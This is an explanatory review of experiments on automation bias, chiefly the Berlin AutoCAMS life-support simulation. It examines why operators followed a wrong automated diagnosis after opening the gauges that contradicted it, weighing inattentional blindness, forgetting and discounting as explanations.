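# Following wrong automated advice after inspecting the data that contradict it

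## What are these errors, and how can anyone tell what an operator looked at?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying aircraft cockpits in which computers had begun to diagnose faults and recommend actions. Researchers have since looked for it in process control, hospitals and other settings where a person works with an automated adviser. Many of the resulting errors occur because the person never checked the advice. Others are harder to explain because the person opened the data that showed the advice was wrong, then followed the advice anyway.

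In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault, and the students could open gauges to check the diagnosis before confirming it. At the end of the session, the aid diagnosed the wrong fault, one that would have left the nitrogen flow at its standard level. One student clicked on the nitrogen flow meter, which showed a reading far below standard, and then confirmed the diagnosis. When the experimenters immediately stopped the simulation and asked what the gauges had shown, the student said the nitrogen flow was standard. Two other students did the same.

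A commission error is following an automated recommendation that is wrong. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it. Despite the names, either error can involve acting or failing to act. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 120 medical students used prescribing software that sometimes raised a false alert against a safe medicine. A student who left the medicine out because of the alert made a commission error, even though the mistake was not prescribing something. A student who prescribed a harmful drug because no alert appeared made an omission error.

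Raw data are the readings, images or records that a person can use to check a recommendation independently of the aid. In the capsule these were the gauges, and in the prescribing task they were the pages of a standard drug reference. The students could open the reference from the alert itself, and Lyell and colleagues told them to trust it wherever it disagreed with the software. A complete check means viewing every item of raw data needed to tell whether the recommendation is right.

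Complacency is checking automation less than the task requires, so identifying it requires a standard for how much checking is enough. Manzey and colleagues worked out this standard for each fault. The simplest faults required two readings, and those of medium difficulty required three or four. The hardest required two readings plus two trial interventions in the system to distinguish between two faults with similar symptoms. A student who opened only half of the required readings was complacent by this measure even if the aid was right, which it nearly always was.

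### The flight-simulation experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this line of research, half of the eighty undergraduates had the aid. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. This task was continuous and demanded the most attention. Students also watched a map and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint. When any of four gauges entered its red zone, they had to press the matching button, or a reset button if three went red together. A gauge that got no response returned to normal after ten seconds.

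Over eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each, there were 100 events. For the aided group, the computer announced events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on another six. The experimenters had told these students that the computer could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. A student who noticed that the computer and the instruments disagreed therefore had no good reason to follow the computer.

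On average, the aided students missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while students without the aid missed 3%. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or about 65%. Only one of the 39 students in that analysis followed none of them, and nine followed all six.

The computer helped enough when it was right to outweigh its failures. Across all 100 events, the aided group averaged 88.67 correct responses, compared with 83.68 for the other group. On average, the students underestimated the computer's accuracy, guessing about 82% when its directives were correct 94% of the time. But those who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints tended to make more errors of both kinds.

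The omission rate can be compared with a control group's, but the commission rate cannot, because the unaided group received no directives to follow. Some of the 65% could therefore be slips that a busy student would have made anyway. Slips probably don't explain most of it, since the unaided group's low miss rate shows that the displays were evidently easy enough to follow. Inexperience doesn't fully explain the errors either. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. Their preparation had included a reminder that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, and on a questionnaire afterwards they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

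The flight task could not show where anyone had looked. The gauges were on the screen throughout, and the experiment recorded button presses and joystick tracking but not gaze. A student who pressed the wrong button might never have glanced at the gauge, or might have read it correctly and followed the computer anyway.

### Two routes to a commission error

Skitka and colleagues named both possibilities in their 1999 article. An operator could make a commission error by "not seeking out confirmatory or disconfirmatory information", or by discounting other sources when the computer supplies a cue, which means taking in the contradicting information but giving it too little weight. If operators are not looking, a designer can make the gauges more prominent, but Skitka thought a remedy would be very difficult to find if they were looking and discounting what they saw.

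She tried to separate the two with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined piloting a twin-engine aircraft after a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students first had to show that they understood which action each source supported. They then chose which engine to turn off 18 times, as the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges varied between 50% and 90%. A score of +1 meant always following the computer, and −1 meant always following the gauges. The reliabilities balanced out across the 18 choices, so if students discounted the gauges, their average score should have been above zero.

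The average for the aircraft scenario was 0.01. Two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear reactor that might be overheating, gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. In the aircraft scenario, the students mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the people in the flight task had failed to check their gauges, rather than discounting them.

That inference goes beyond what the scenarios show. Students read both facts, were tested on whether they had understood them, and were told how far to trust each. They did not have to use a joystick or read a gauge that reset itself after ten seconds. The result is good evidence that people who have both facts in mind do not automatically favour a computer, but it does not show whether an operator looking at a gauge has both facts in mind. The averages also hide differences between students. Scores in the aircraft scenario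 fell into two clusters, one leaning towards the computer and one towards the gauges, so some individuals may well discount gauges even if students as a group do not.

The scenarios showed a different influence, a preference for acting over doing nothing. In the reactor scenario, students leaned towards the computer when it called for a shutdown (average 0.36) and about as far towards the gauges when the gauges implied one (−0.38). In the flight task, the computer's directives consistently called for an action, while the gauges usually implied no action or a different one. Part of the 65% could therefore reflect a preference for acting that has little to do with computers.

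The student with the nitrogen gauge fits neither route well. "Not seeking" is a poor description of the error, because the student opened every reading needed to expose the wrong diagnosis. Discounting fits poorly too, because to discount a low reading, a person must first know that it is low, and this student reported it as standard.

The first route could still explain the nitrogen case if opening a gauge out of habit, with one's mind on something else, counted as not really seeking. Psychologists distinguish overt attention, which is where a person looks or which information a person opens, from covert attention, which is how far the mind processes what is looked at. An experimenter can record overt attention but has to infer covert attention. An operator who never opens the gauge has failed in overt attention, while the nitrogen case looks like intact overt attention with little covert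 attention. Manzey and colleagues thought this different enough to deserve its own category, which they called looking but not seeing. They likened it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. Another possible reading is that the student took in the low value but had forgotten it by the time the question came.

### Recording what an operator inspected

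Identifying these errors depends on knowing that the operator's check was complete. To establish this, researchers have relied mainly on mouse clicks, eye tracking and how long information stays open, and each measure has a different limitation.

In the capsule simulation, the readings are hidden until the operator clicks on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph. The value then appears for ten seconds, and the computer logs the click. If the log contains no click on the flow meter, the operator cannot have read the flow during that check. A click is much weaker evidence that the operator did read it. The students in the simulation also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random, so a flow value could stay on the screen for its full ten seconds while the student was busy with something else.

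In other systems, such as MouselabWEB, a value appears only while the cursor rests on its box, so the log records how long each item was viewed as well as whether it was opened. *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure* used MouselabWEB and treats such data as comparable to eye tracking. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* is more cautious about the method, because moving a cursor takes effort and that effort can change how people process information. In research on automation, the effort of a click might discourage checks that people would have made with a glance, or it might make each check more deliberate than a glance would be.

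Cursor tracking also misses involuntary glances. *MouseView.js* presents a tool that blurs the display except for a small window, which the viewer moves with the mouse. Its results resembled those of eye tracking when people explored a picture voluntarily, but it did not detect when their attention was drawn by reflex. A cursor log could easily miss a glance at a warning light that briefly draws the operator's eye.

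Eye tracking avoids the extra effort, and it works with ordinary displays whose gauges are visible all the time. It records the eye's position from moment to moment, including fixations, the pauses in which the eye rests on one spot. But the tracker estimates gaze direction from a camera image of the eye, and changing the software settings can change the number and length of fixations (Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2025, *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*). Two laboratories could in principle disagree about whether a pilot fixated a display because they had set different minimum fixation durations.

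The larger problem, as Hooge and colleagues stress, is that researchers have to infer attention from signs such as the position and duration of fixations. They usually rely on the eye-mind hypothesis, roughly the assumption that people are processing whatever they are fixating, but its use remains contentious. Hooge and colleagues quote the reading researcher Keith Rayner, who held that most of the time the eyes and covert attention are in the same place, or attention has already moved to where the eyes will land next. That is a reasonable working rule for averages over thousands of fixations, but it is less useful for a single wrong decision, which may be one of the exceptions.

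Time is the easiest thing to record. A log can record how long a page of a drug reference stayed open or, as in the capsule, how many seconds an operator spent on average per reading opened. An extremely short time shows that the operator didn't work through the information, since nobody can get through a page of drug interactions in half a second. Other short times are ambiguous. *Learning in Interactive Decision-Making*, a study of how people learn in strategic situations, notes that a short response time can mean careless exploration of the information or practised use of an efficient strategy. An experienced operator who knows which digit matters may need less time than a novice who takes in nothing. Long times are also ambiguous, because the operator may be puzzling over a contradiction or may have turned to another task and left the page open.

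A click therefore shows that the operator opened a reading, and a fixation shows where the eye pointed, but neither shows understanding. To get closer to measuring understanding, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the aid's last diagnosis. They asked which fault the aid had named, which readings the student had opened, and how the critical readings related to each other. They could then compare the answers with the click log. An answer that correctly gives the contradicting value is fairly strong evidence that the student took it in. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the student may have never processed the reading, misread it or forgotten it.

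## How often do operators err after checking everything they needed?

Dietrich Manzey's laboratory in Berlin has run a series of experiments with the capsule simulation, called AutoCAMS. In three of them, the researchers counted how many of the students who followed a wrong diagnosis had first opened every reading needed to expose it. The proportion was about 20% in one experiment, 45% in another and 61% in a third. These are percentages of the students who erred, and the published counts give only a lower limit on the chance that someone who checks everything will still err. That limit is about 6% in one experiment and just over 30% in the other two.

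### The simulation, step by step

AutoCAMS simulates an automatic life-support system that keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits. Faults occur from time to time, such as a failed sensor or a valve that leaks, blocks or sticks open. A red master alarm then comes on, a clock starts counting the seconds since the fault began, and the automated aid displays its diagnosis.

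The operator can accept the diagnosis at once or check it first by opening the hidden readings and comparing them with what the diagnosed fault would produce. The operator then sends a repair order, and the repair takes 60 seconds. If the order was right, the alarm turns green and the system returns to automatic control. If it was wrong, the alarm stays red, and the operator has to keep the affected subsystem stable by hand until he or she sends the right order.

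Checking did not take long, even though the side tasks with the carbon dioxide level and the icon continued throughout. In the first of the two experiments that Manzey and colleagues reported in 2012, students with an aid took 21 to 29 seconds on average to get from the alarm to the correct repair order.

These students knew the system well by then. They had spent most of a 4.5-hour session learning to find and manage every fault without help, and had passed a written test on the procedures. On the second day they practised with the aid, which made no mistakes during practice. The experimenters told them that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses before sending a repair order. In the first 40 minutes of the experiment proper, everyone worked without the aid, and the groups got between 81% and 87% of the faults right at the first attempt, though many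 of the students later made errors on the same task when they had the aid.

### Deciding in advance how much checking is enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a fault does not by itself show that an operator checked too little, because even someone who divides attention among several instruments as well as anyone could will sometimes miss things. They argued that before calling an operator complacent, a researcher must work out how an ideal operator would have sampled the instruments and then show that the real one sampled less.

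In AutoCAMS, each fault produces its own pattern of symptoms, so the Berlin researchers could list the readings that distinguish one fault from all the others and compare that list with the click log. They counted only readings that a student opened between the alarm and the repair order.

For the 2012 experiments, Manzey and colleagues listed the necessary readings, which were the two to four needed to settle whether a diagnosis is right, and the relevant readings, which also included others that were useful but dispensable. In the first experiment, students with an aid opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average, and this hardly changed over two hours of work with the aid, but they opened fewer and fewer of the relevant ones. A researcher with only the longer list might have concluded that the students were growing complacent, when they may have been learning which readings they could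 skip.

Students checked slightly less thoroughly when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when a fault required two readings, and 91.1% when it also required trial interventions in the system. Students whose aid carried out the repair for them were the most likely to skip the interventions.

Counting readings in this way meets only part of Moray and Inagaki's demand. It establishes what a person must open to check one diagnosis, but it assumes that every diagnosis should be checked. An ideal operator with two other jobs and an aid that has been right twenty times in a row might reasonably check less. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses this wider problem for a flight simulation with several tasks. Its model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and looks for the lowest. Applying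 the model to earlier data showed that people working with constantly reliable automation monitored inefficiently but became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with complacency.

The objection is weaker for AutoCAMS, because the experimenters had told the students to check. It does not apply to errors that followed a complete check, since those students opened everything on the list. But the list sets no minimum for how long or how carefully a person should look.

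### The experiments of 2008

In an experiment that Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published in 2008, 21% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis, according to Manzey and colleagues. Most of them had not checked enough, and few of the participants who had checked everything followed it.

The error was far more common in a second experiment from the same year, which Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, describe. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following the instructions. Over 100 minutes, 14 faults occurred. The aid diagnosed eleven correctly, gave no alarm for two, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. Of the 23 students, 74% followed it, which works out at 17 people. (Manzey and colleagues later gave the figure as 75%, which would be 18 of the 24 recruits.)

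About 20% of the students who erred, or three or four people, had opened every reading they needed. The rest had not, so incomplete checking is enough to explain most of the errors in this experiment. The students who erred had also checked less during the first nine faults, when the aid was always right. They opened 49% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 89% for the six students who later caught the mistake.

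Bahner and colleagues designed the experiment to find out what people learn from an aid's failures. During training, half of the students experienced two faults for which the aid gave no alarm, while the other half were only told that failures might happen. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of the students with that experience failed to notice in time, compared with 80% of the others. But the experience did not make them check diagnoses any more thoroughly, and they followed the wrong diagnosis about as often as the others. In an earlier experiment by the same group, students who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor the system any more closely when there was no alarm.

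People apparently learn to distrust only the function that failed. By the fourteenth fault, the aid had already missed two others in the same session, but about three quarters of the students still accepted its diagnosis of the fourteenth.

### Eleven students who had looked

Unlike the flight-simulation experiment, the first of the 2012 experiments included a group of people who faced the same fault without any advice. Manzey and colleagues divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group worked by hand throughout. A second had an aid that only named the fault, and a third had one that also listed what to do. The fourth group's aid carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. While the aids worked properly, students who had one got almost every diagnosis right, compared with 91% for those without.

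After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of 42 students (43%) followed it: six whose aid only named the fault, seven whose aid also listed the actions, and five whose aid did the repair. There was no reliable difference between the versions. Of the 14 students who worked by hand, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. With so few students in that group, one more mistake would have doubled its error rate to 14%, but the fault can't have been very hard to identify for people who had to rely on the readings.

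Eleven of the 18 students who erred had checked all the necessary readings, and the other seven had skipped at least one. On average, the students who erred had not opened a reliably smaller proportion of these readings than those who caught the mistake.

While the aid was right, both groups spent about the same time on each reading, a few seconds. When the diagnosis was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down sharply, while those who followed the diagnosis kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues took this as a hint that the students who followed it had not noticed the contradiction, though the others may have slowed down because they had already noticed it. They also averaged the times over all 18 students who erred, including the seven who had not checked everything they needed, so the pace of the eleven who had is unknown.

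### What the students could report afterwards

The second experiment was designed to examine what had happened in such cases. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported it in 2010 in *Misuse of automation*, and it forms the second half of the 2012 article. The participants were 88 engineering students, who all used the version of the aid that carried out the repair itself. They had more preparation than the earlier students. After a four-hour practice session, they returned for a 45-minute test of handling faults by hand, and only those who passed continued.

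The experimenters varied how long the aid had worked properly before its final diagnosis, which was wrong, and whether it had already failed once at the start of the session. They told all participants to expect five half-hour blocks so that nobody could predict when the session would end.

Eleven of the 88 followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings, and the other five had. The experimenters sorted those five by what they said about the readings after the simulation stopped.

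The log recorded that the student who misreported the nitrogen flow had clicked on that meter and every other necessary reading between the alarm and the confirmation, which ruled out an incomplete check. Because the student reported a standard flow, the experimenters classed the error as a complete check without awareness. They would have classed it as discounting if the student had reported a low flow.

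The wrong answer was also the one the aid's diagnosis implied, and two other students gave it. A fourth student had opened two critical readings but could not say how they related to each other. The fifth reported all the contradicting information correctly but had followed the aid anyway, and could not give a clear reason. Of the 88 students, only this one made an error that fits the definition of discounting.

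Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, four (about 5%) could not recall all the necessary readings they had opened, compared with four out of five of those who checked everything and erred. The difference is large, but students who had just noticed a contradiction had a good reason to remember the readings that revealed it.

### One earlier failure

Students were much less likely to follow the aid's wrong diagnosis at the end of the session if it had already given them one at the start. Two of the 44 students who had seen the earlier error followed the final wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen the aid make a mistake before (20.4%).

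| Wrong diagnosis earlier in the session? | Errors after 5 correct diagnoses | Errors after 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Reichenbach and colleagues expected errors to become more common the longer the aid worked properly, but they found no sign of this. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, fewer made errors after twenty correct diagnoses than after five, although the difference was only three people and could easily be due to chance.

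Two groups of students worked with the aid for the full two hours. Those who saw it fail early rated it much less trustworthy afterwards. Their trust gradually recovered as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but their checking did not fall correspondingly. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings across the session, compared with 92.0% for the students who saw no early failure.

More thorough checking probably explains part of the drop in errors. It is unclear whether an early failure also makes people take in more of the information they open, because neither report of the experiment identifies which groups the five students with complete checks came from.

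The Berlin laboratory also ran the simulation with 32 engineering students who each worked one session during the day and another between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Half of them received the aid's only wrong diagnosis during the day, and seven of those 16 followed it, almost the same rate as in the first experiment of 2012. Of the 16 who received it at night, one followed it. The students checked more when they were tired, opening 97% of the necessary readings at night and 92% during the day. They may have been compensating because they knew they were likely to make mistakes in that state.

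Incomplete checks contributed more to the errors here. All nine students who caught the mistake during the day had opened every necessary reading, while the seven who missed it had opened 61.5% of them on average. An average that low means at least three of the seven skipped a necessary reading.

### From the share of errors to the risk of error

When nearly everybody checks everything, most errors will come from people who checked everything, even if checking helps a lot. So the eleven out of 18 isn't evidence that checking does little good. An operator deciding whether to bother would want to know what share of all the people who make a complete check still follow the wrong diagnosis.

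To calculate the risk of erring after a complete check, one needs to know how many people checked everything and erred, and how many checked everything and caught the mistake. The articles report only the first number. The risk is lowest if everyone who caught the mistake had checked everything, because the group of complete checkers is then as large as possible. In the first experiment of 2012, 24 students caught the mistake and 11 erred after a complete check, so the risk was at least 11 in 35, or 31%.

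| Experiment | Students who erred | Of these, after a complete check | Lowest possible risk after a complete check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 | 3 or 4 (about 20%) | 33% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 11 (61%) | 31% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 | 5 (45%) | 6% |

The 2008 experiment shows most clearly that the share of errors that follow a complete check doesn't measure the risk of erring after one. Only about a fifth of its errors followed a complete check, yet the lowest possible risk is about the same as in the experiment where the share was three times as large. The share was probably small because so few of the students checked completely.

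In the second experiment of 2012, no check involved more than four steps, so a student who skipped any step completed at most 75% of the check. The less careful of the two groups that worked for the full two hours averaged 92%, so at least two thirds of its checks must have been complete. If the students who caught the last wrong diagnosis checked it at least that well, the risk of error was between 6% and 9% after a complete check and 19% or more after an incomplete one. Checking everything seems to have helped, unless the students who did so were also more careful in other ways.

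The first experiment does not support even that conclusion. If the students who caught the mistake made complete checks no more often than those who missed it, the risk of error after a complete check was about 43%, the same as the overall error rate, and checking everything made no difference. If all the students who caught the mistake made complete checks, the risk was 31%, and checking everything made a large difference. But even 31% is more than four times the error rate of the students who worked by hand, which was 1 in 14. Those students also had to open readings to find the fault, but they had no wrong answer on the screen while they did it.

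The gap between the two 2012 experiments is hard to explain. Half of the students in the second experiment met early failures, which explains some of the gap but not all of it. Among the 44 who had no such warning, the lowest possible risk is still only between 8% and 13%, depending on how many of the five students belonged to this half. The practical test may have kept out people who would have struggled with the readings, or the last fault may have been easier to recognise. Chance could also have played a part.

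All of these estimates rest on very few people. The three experiments in the table contain a total of 19 or 20 errors after a complete check, and only five of the students who made them were asked what they had seen. Each student received just one misleading diagnosis, at the end, so we can't tell whether the same people would err again or whether anyone might occasionally do so. All the experiments also come from one laboratory and use one simulation, so they can't show how much the results depend on having to click to see the readings.

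The participants were engineering students, whom Manzey and colleagues considered fairly similar to the people who operate such systems. Professional experience is unlikely to remove the problem altogether, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found automation bias in experts as well as novices. However, a few hours in a laboratory cannot reproduce the months or years that an operator spends with the same aid. The students were no more likely to err after twenty correct diagnoses from the aid than after five, but we can infer little from this about the effect of several thousand.

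## Did they fail to see the data, or see them and forget?

The student who reported a standard nitrogen flow did so after confirming the diagnosis, and the report has several possible explanations. The student may never have taken in the low value, or may have taken it in and forgotten it seconds later while opening other gauges or recording the carbon dioxide level. The student may also have known that the flow was low, followed the aid anyway, and later remembered a standard flow because that made sense of the decision. In that case the student discounted the low value, though the later report makes it look as if the student never took it in.

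The false answer doesn't show which of these accounts is right. The aid's diagnosis implied a standard flow, so a student who couldn't remember the gauge reading, for whatever reason, could have inferred "standard" from the diagnosis.

### Missing what is in plain view

Manzey and colleagues thought that most of these students had never taken in the value, and compared this to inattentional blindness, a phenomenon that the psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock made widely known in the 1990s. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) describes Mack and Rock's experiments. People judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on a later trial an unexpected shape appeared near the cross. The experimenters then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. In some of the experiments, more than 80% had not. The usual interpretation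 is that people whose attention is elsewhere do not consciously see the object at all.

In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, which are small, white and round. One scan also contained a large, dark picture of a gorilla. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) says that the radiologists almost always fixated on or near the gorilla.

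Nobody had asked the radiologists to look for a gorilla, whereas the students in AutoCAMS opened the flow meter to find out the flow. But people also miss things that matter to their task. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment by Pammer and colleagues in which participants saw a picture of a road for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive there. One in ten did not report a child running towards the road, and more than half missed an adult or child standing beside it. However, these participants had only 1.5 seconds to view a whole street, while the students in AutoCAMS had several seconds for a single reading.

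Expertise seems to give little protection against missing something in plain view. In *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022) combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. They attributed this to the analysts' skill at filtering out what did not matter. The finding may not carry over to a gauge that contradicts a diagnosis, because an expert has good reason not to filter that out.

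### A by-product of ordinary vision

Road-safety researchers coined the phrase "looked but failed to see" for drivers who insisted after a collision that they had looked but had not seen the other vehicle. Wolfe and colleagues extend it to people who miss typing errors, tumours, and the gorillas used in attention experiments. They argue that a normally working visual system produces all of these misses.

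In their account, the eyes rest on one spot for about a quarter of a second, which limits how much a person can identify. In a display of scattered letters, some 17 might be close enough to that spot to identify, but there is time for 12 at most. Once attention selects an item, evidence about what it is builds up until the person can recognise it. If this takes too long, a kind of timer stops the process and attention moves on. The person is still likely to feel that they saw and understood whatever was there.

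The best evidence for the timer comes from a task in which participants searched arrays of photographs for three specific objects, such as a particular shoe, and for anything in three categories, such as fruit. When the specific objects were much more common, participants missed category targets at seven times the rate of specific ones. Recognising a lemon as fruit takes longer than recognising a memorised shoe, and people who mostly find shoes learn to move on quickly. Wolfe and colleagues see no reason why participants would have attended to lemons less often than to shoes, so they conclude that participants attended to some of the lemons and still missed them. They infer this from error rates and response times, because they did not record attention to each item. The task is still closer to the AutoCAMS case than the gorilla study is, because participants were looking for the items they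 missed.

Such a timer might explain why students who followed the wrong diagnosis kept to their usual pace. After 18 correct diagnoses, a student could have learned to leave each gauge after a few seconds, whatever it showed. But recognising an object takes a fraction of a second, so a few seconds should be ample time to take in one value. The timer would more plausibly cut short the next step, comparing the value with the diagnosis. However, a student who had taken in the value and only failed to compare it should have been able to report it afterwards, and three of the students who were asked reported it wrongly. The explanation therefore also requires some forgetting. Wolfe and colleagues leave open how much of the problem is due to memory.

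### Seen, then lost

Wolfe proposed in 1999 that much of what looks like inattentional blindness is really inattentional amnesia. On this view, people see the unexpected object for a moment but do not store it in a form they can report when the experimenter later asks about it.

*Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) traces the evidence that people see something and then forget it to experiments by Cathleen Moore and Howard Egeth. People judged which of two lines was longer while dots in the background formed patterns that make equal lines look unequal. The patterns shifted their judgments even when they could not report having seen any pattern. But this effect does not show that anyone consciously saw the pattern and then forgot it, because the visual system might have used the dots without the person being aware of them.

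The stronger evidence that people forget what they have looked at comes from driving. In *The 'Saw but Forgot' error*, Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019) had drivers approach a crossroads in a simulator built around a real car. In the first study, the 30 drivers in the memory group met two vehicles on the main road, one from each side. On some trials, unpredictably, the screen went white as they reached the junction, and they had to name the vehicles and point to where each had been. They failed to report one of the two in 20 of these trials (7.4%). The unreported vehicle was a motorcycle 14 times, a car four times and a large vehicle twice. Across all three studies, drivers failed to report between 13% and 18% of the motorcycles. In the later studies, drivers were questioned as they pulled out in front of the oncoming vehicle, and they had often looked directly at the motorcycle they failed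 to report.

How long drivers had looked at the motorcycle did not predict whether they reported it. They were more likely to leave it out if they had made several head movements since looking at it, and if more time had passed. Robbins and colleagues argue that later events cannot change how well a driver took in the motorcycle, so the link suggests a memory failure in which each new view of the junction interferes with the one before.

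The extra head movements could also be a result of not having seen the motorcycle. A driver who has seen it may keep watching it, while one who has not may go on scanning the rest of the junction. The finding fits forgetting well, but it does not rule out that drivers failed to see the motorcycle.

The same kind of interference could easily arise in AutoCAMS. Each reading soon disappeared, so a student who opened the nitrogen flow meter early in the check had to remember the value while opening the next gauge, and perhaps while dealing with the carbon dioxide log. If forgetting is the cause, a display that kept each reading visible until the decision should prevent many of these errors, but it would help much less if the student never registered the value.

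### When "no" does not mean blind

The blindness and amnesia accounts both rely on people's reports that they saw nothing. In five experiments with more than 25,000 people, Nartker and colleagues (2025) tested whether to take such reports at face value. The first used Mack and Rock's cross task with an unexpected red line to the left or right, and 28.6% of participants said they had noticed nothing unusual. When these people were told that there had been a line and asked which side it was on, 63.6% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If each of them had either known the side or guessed, about 27% must have known, since 27% plus half of the remaining 73% comes to 63.5%. But many may instead have had a faint impression of the line.

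They also measured how reluctant people were to say yes. In the fifth experiment an object crossed the screen for several seconds, except for a quarter of the participants, who saw no extra object. When the object appeared, 71% said they had noticed something. When it did not, about 7% said so anyway. Signal detection theory turns two such rates, the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*, into separate measures of sensitivity and bias:

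*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, was 2.01, so people could tell quite well whether the object had been there. The bias, *c*, was 0.45. A value above zero means that people lean towards "no" whether or not there was an object, so some of those who denied seeing anything were apparently being cautious.

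This caution could account for the student who had opened two critical readings and could not say how they related. It does not account for the three who gave a definite wrong value, since a cautious person would more likely have said "I don't know". Those three may still have had partial knowledge, because a single open question can miss what a forced choice or further guesses would reveal. When Chia-Chien Wu and Jeremy Wolfe asked people to track up to 32 objects and then find one of them, people often clicked in the wrong place first, but reached the target in far fewer further clicks than random guessing would need. The AutoCAMS questionnaire did not test for this kind of partial knowledge.

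### Remembering cues that never appeared

People's accounts of a decision can also include things that did not happen. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulator with computerised displays, in scenarios that gave them chances to make omission and commission errors. One event was a false engine-fire message of the kind described earlier. The study found that when pilots later described how they had decided, they were likely to "remember" cues expected in a real fire that the simulator had never shown, which researchers call phantom memory.

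In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey compared the false reports in AutoCAMS to phantom memory, and suggested that the students might have been justifying their decisions after the fact. Manzey was also first author of the 2012 article, which explains the same reports by inattention. If people can remember a fire indicator that was never lit, they can also remember a low flow as a standard one, so the student may have known the true value when deciding. All five errors after a complete check could then have been discounting, rather than only the one that the experimenters classed that way.

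However, phantom memory does not establish that this happened. A pilot who never looked at the other indicators might assume that they had agreed with the message, and then describe the assumption as a memory. This would fill a gap in memory without any need to justify the decision, and it could follow from blindness or forgetting as easily as from discounting. The timing in AutoCAMS also counts somewhat against the justification account. The simulation stopped as soon as the student had decided, which left very little time for a changed memory to form, whereas the pilots were describing an earlier decision. The one student who recalled the contradiction had also made the same mistake as the others, without inventing a standard flow to excuse it.

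### What the two AutoCAMS indicators are worth

The evidence that students looked at the data without seeing them comes from recall and inspection time. The recall evidence is stronger. Four of the five students who erred failed at recall, compared with four of the 77 who did not err. If recall were unrelated to error, a gap at least this large would occur about twice in 10,000 tries (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.0002). Chance is therefore a poor explanation, although the two counts don't measure quite the same thing. The 77 had to recall which readings they had opened, whereas the failures among the five were mostly about what the readings showed.

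Students who noticed the contradiction are a poor comparison group, because noticing it makes the readings behind it memorable. A fairer comparison would be with students who had just checked and accepted a correct diagnosis, since nothing in their gauges contradicted the aid. If they too were vague about what they had seen, then poor recall is normal after a routine check and does little to explain why five people erred. The recall question would have to concern a detail that the diagnosis does not imply, because otherwise a student could infer the answer.

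Inspection time has a similar weakness, because the students who caught the wrong diagnosis may have slowed down only after noticing the contradiction. The students who followed the diagnosis did not slow down, but this is ambiguous too. Manzey and colleagues took it as evidence against discounting. They also thought the students were unlikely to have misunderstood the readings, because they were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. But a student who sees a low flow and immediately decides that the aid must be right has no reason to slow down. The driving results add to the doubt, because the time people spent looking did not predict what they could report.

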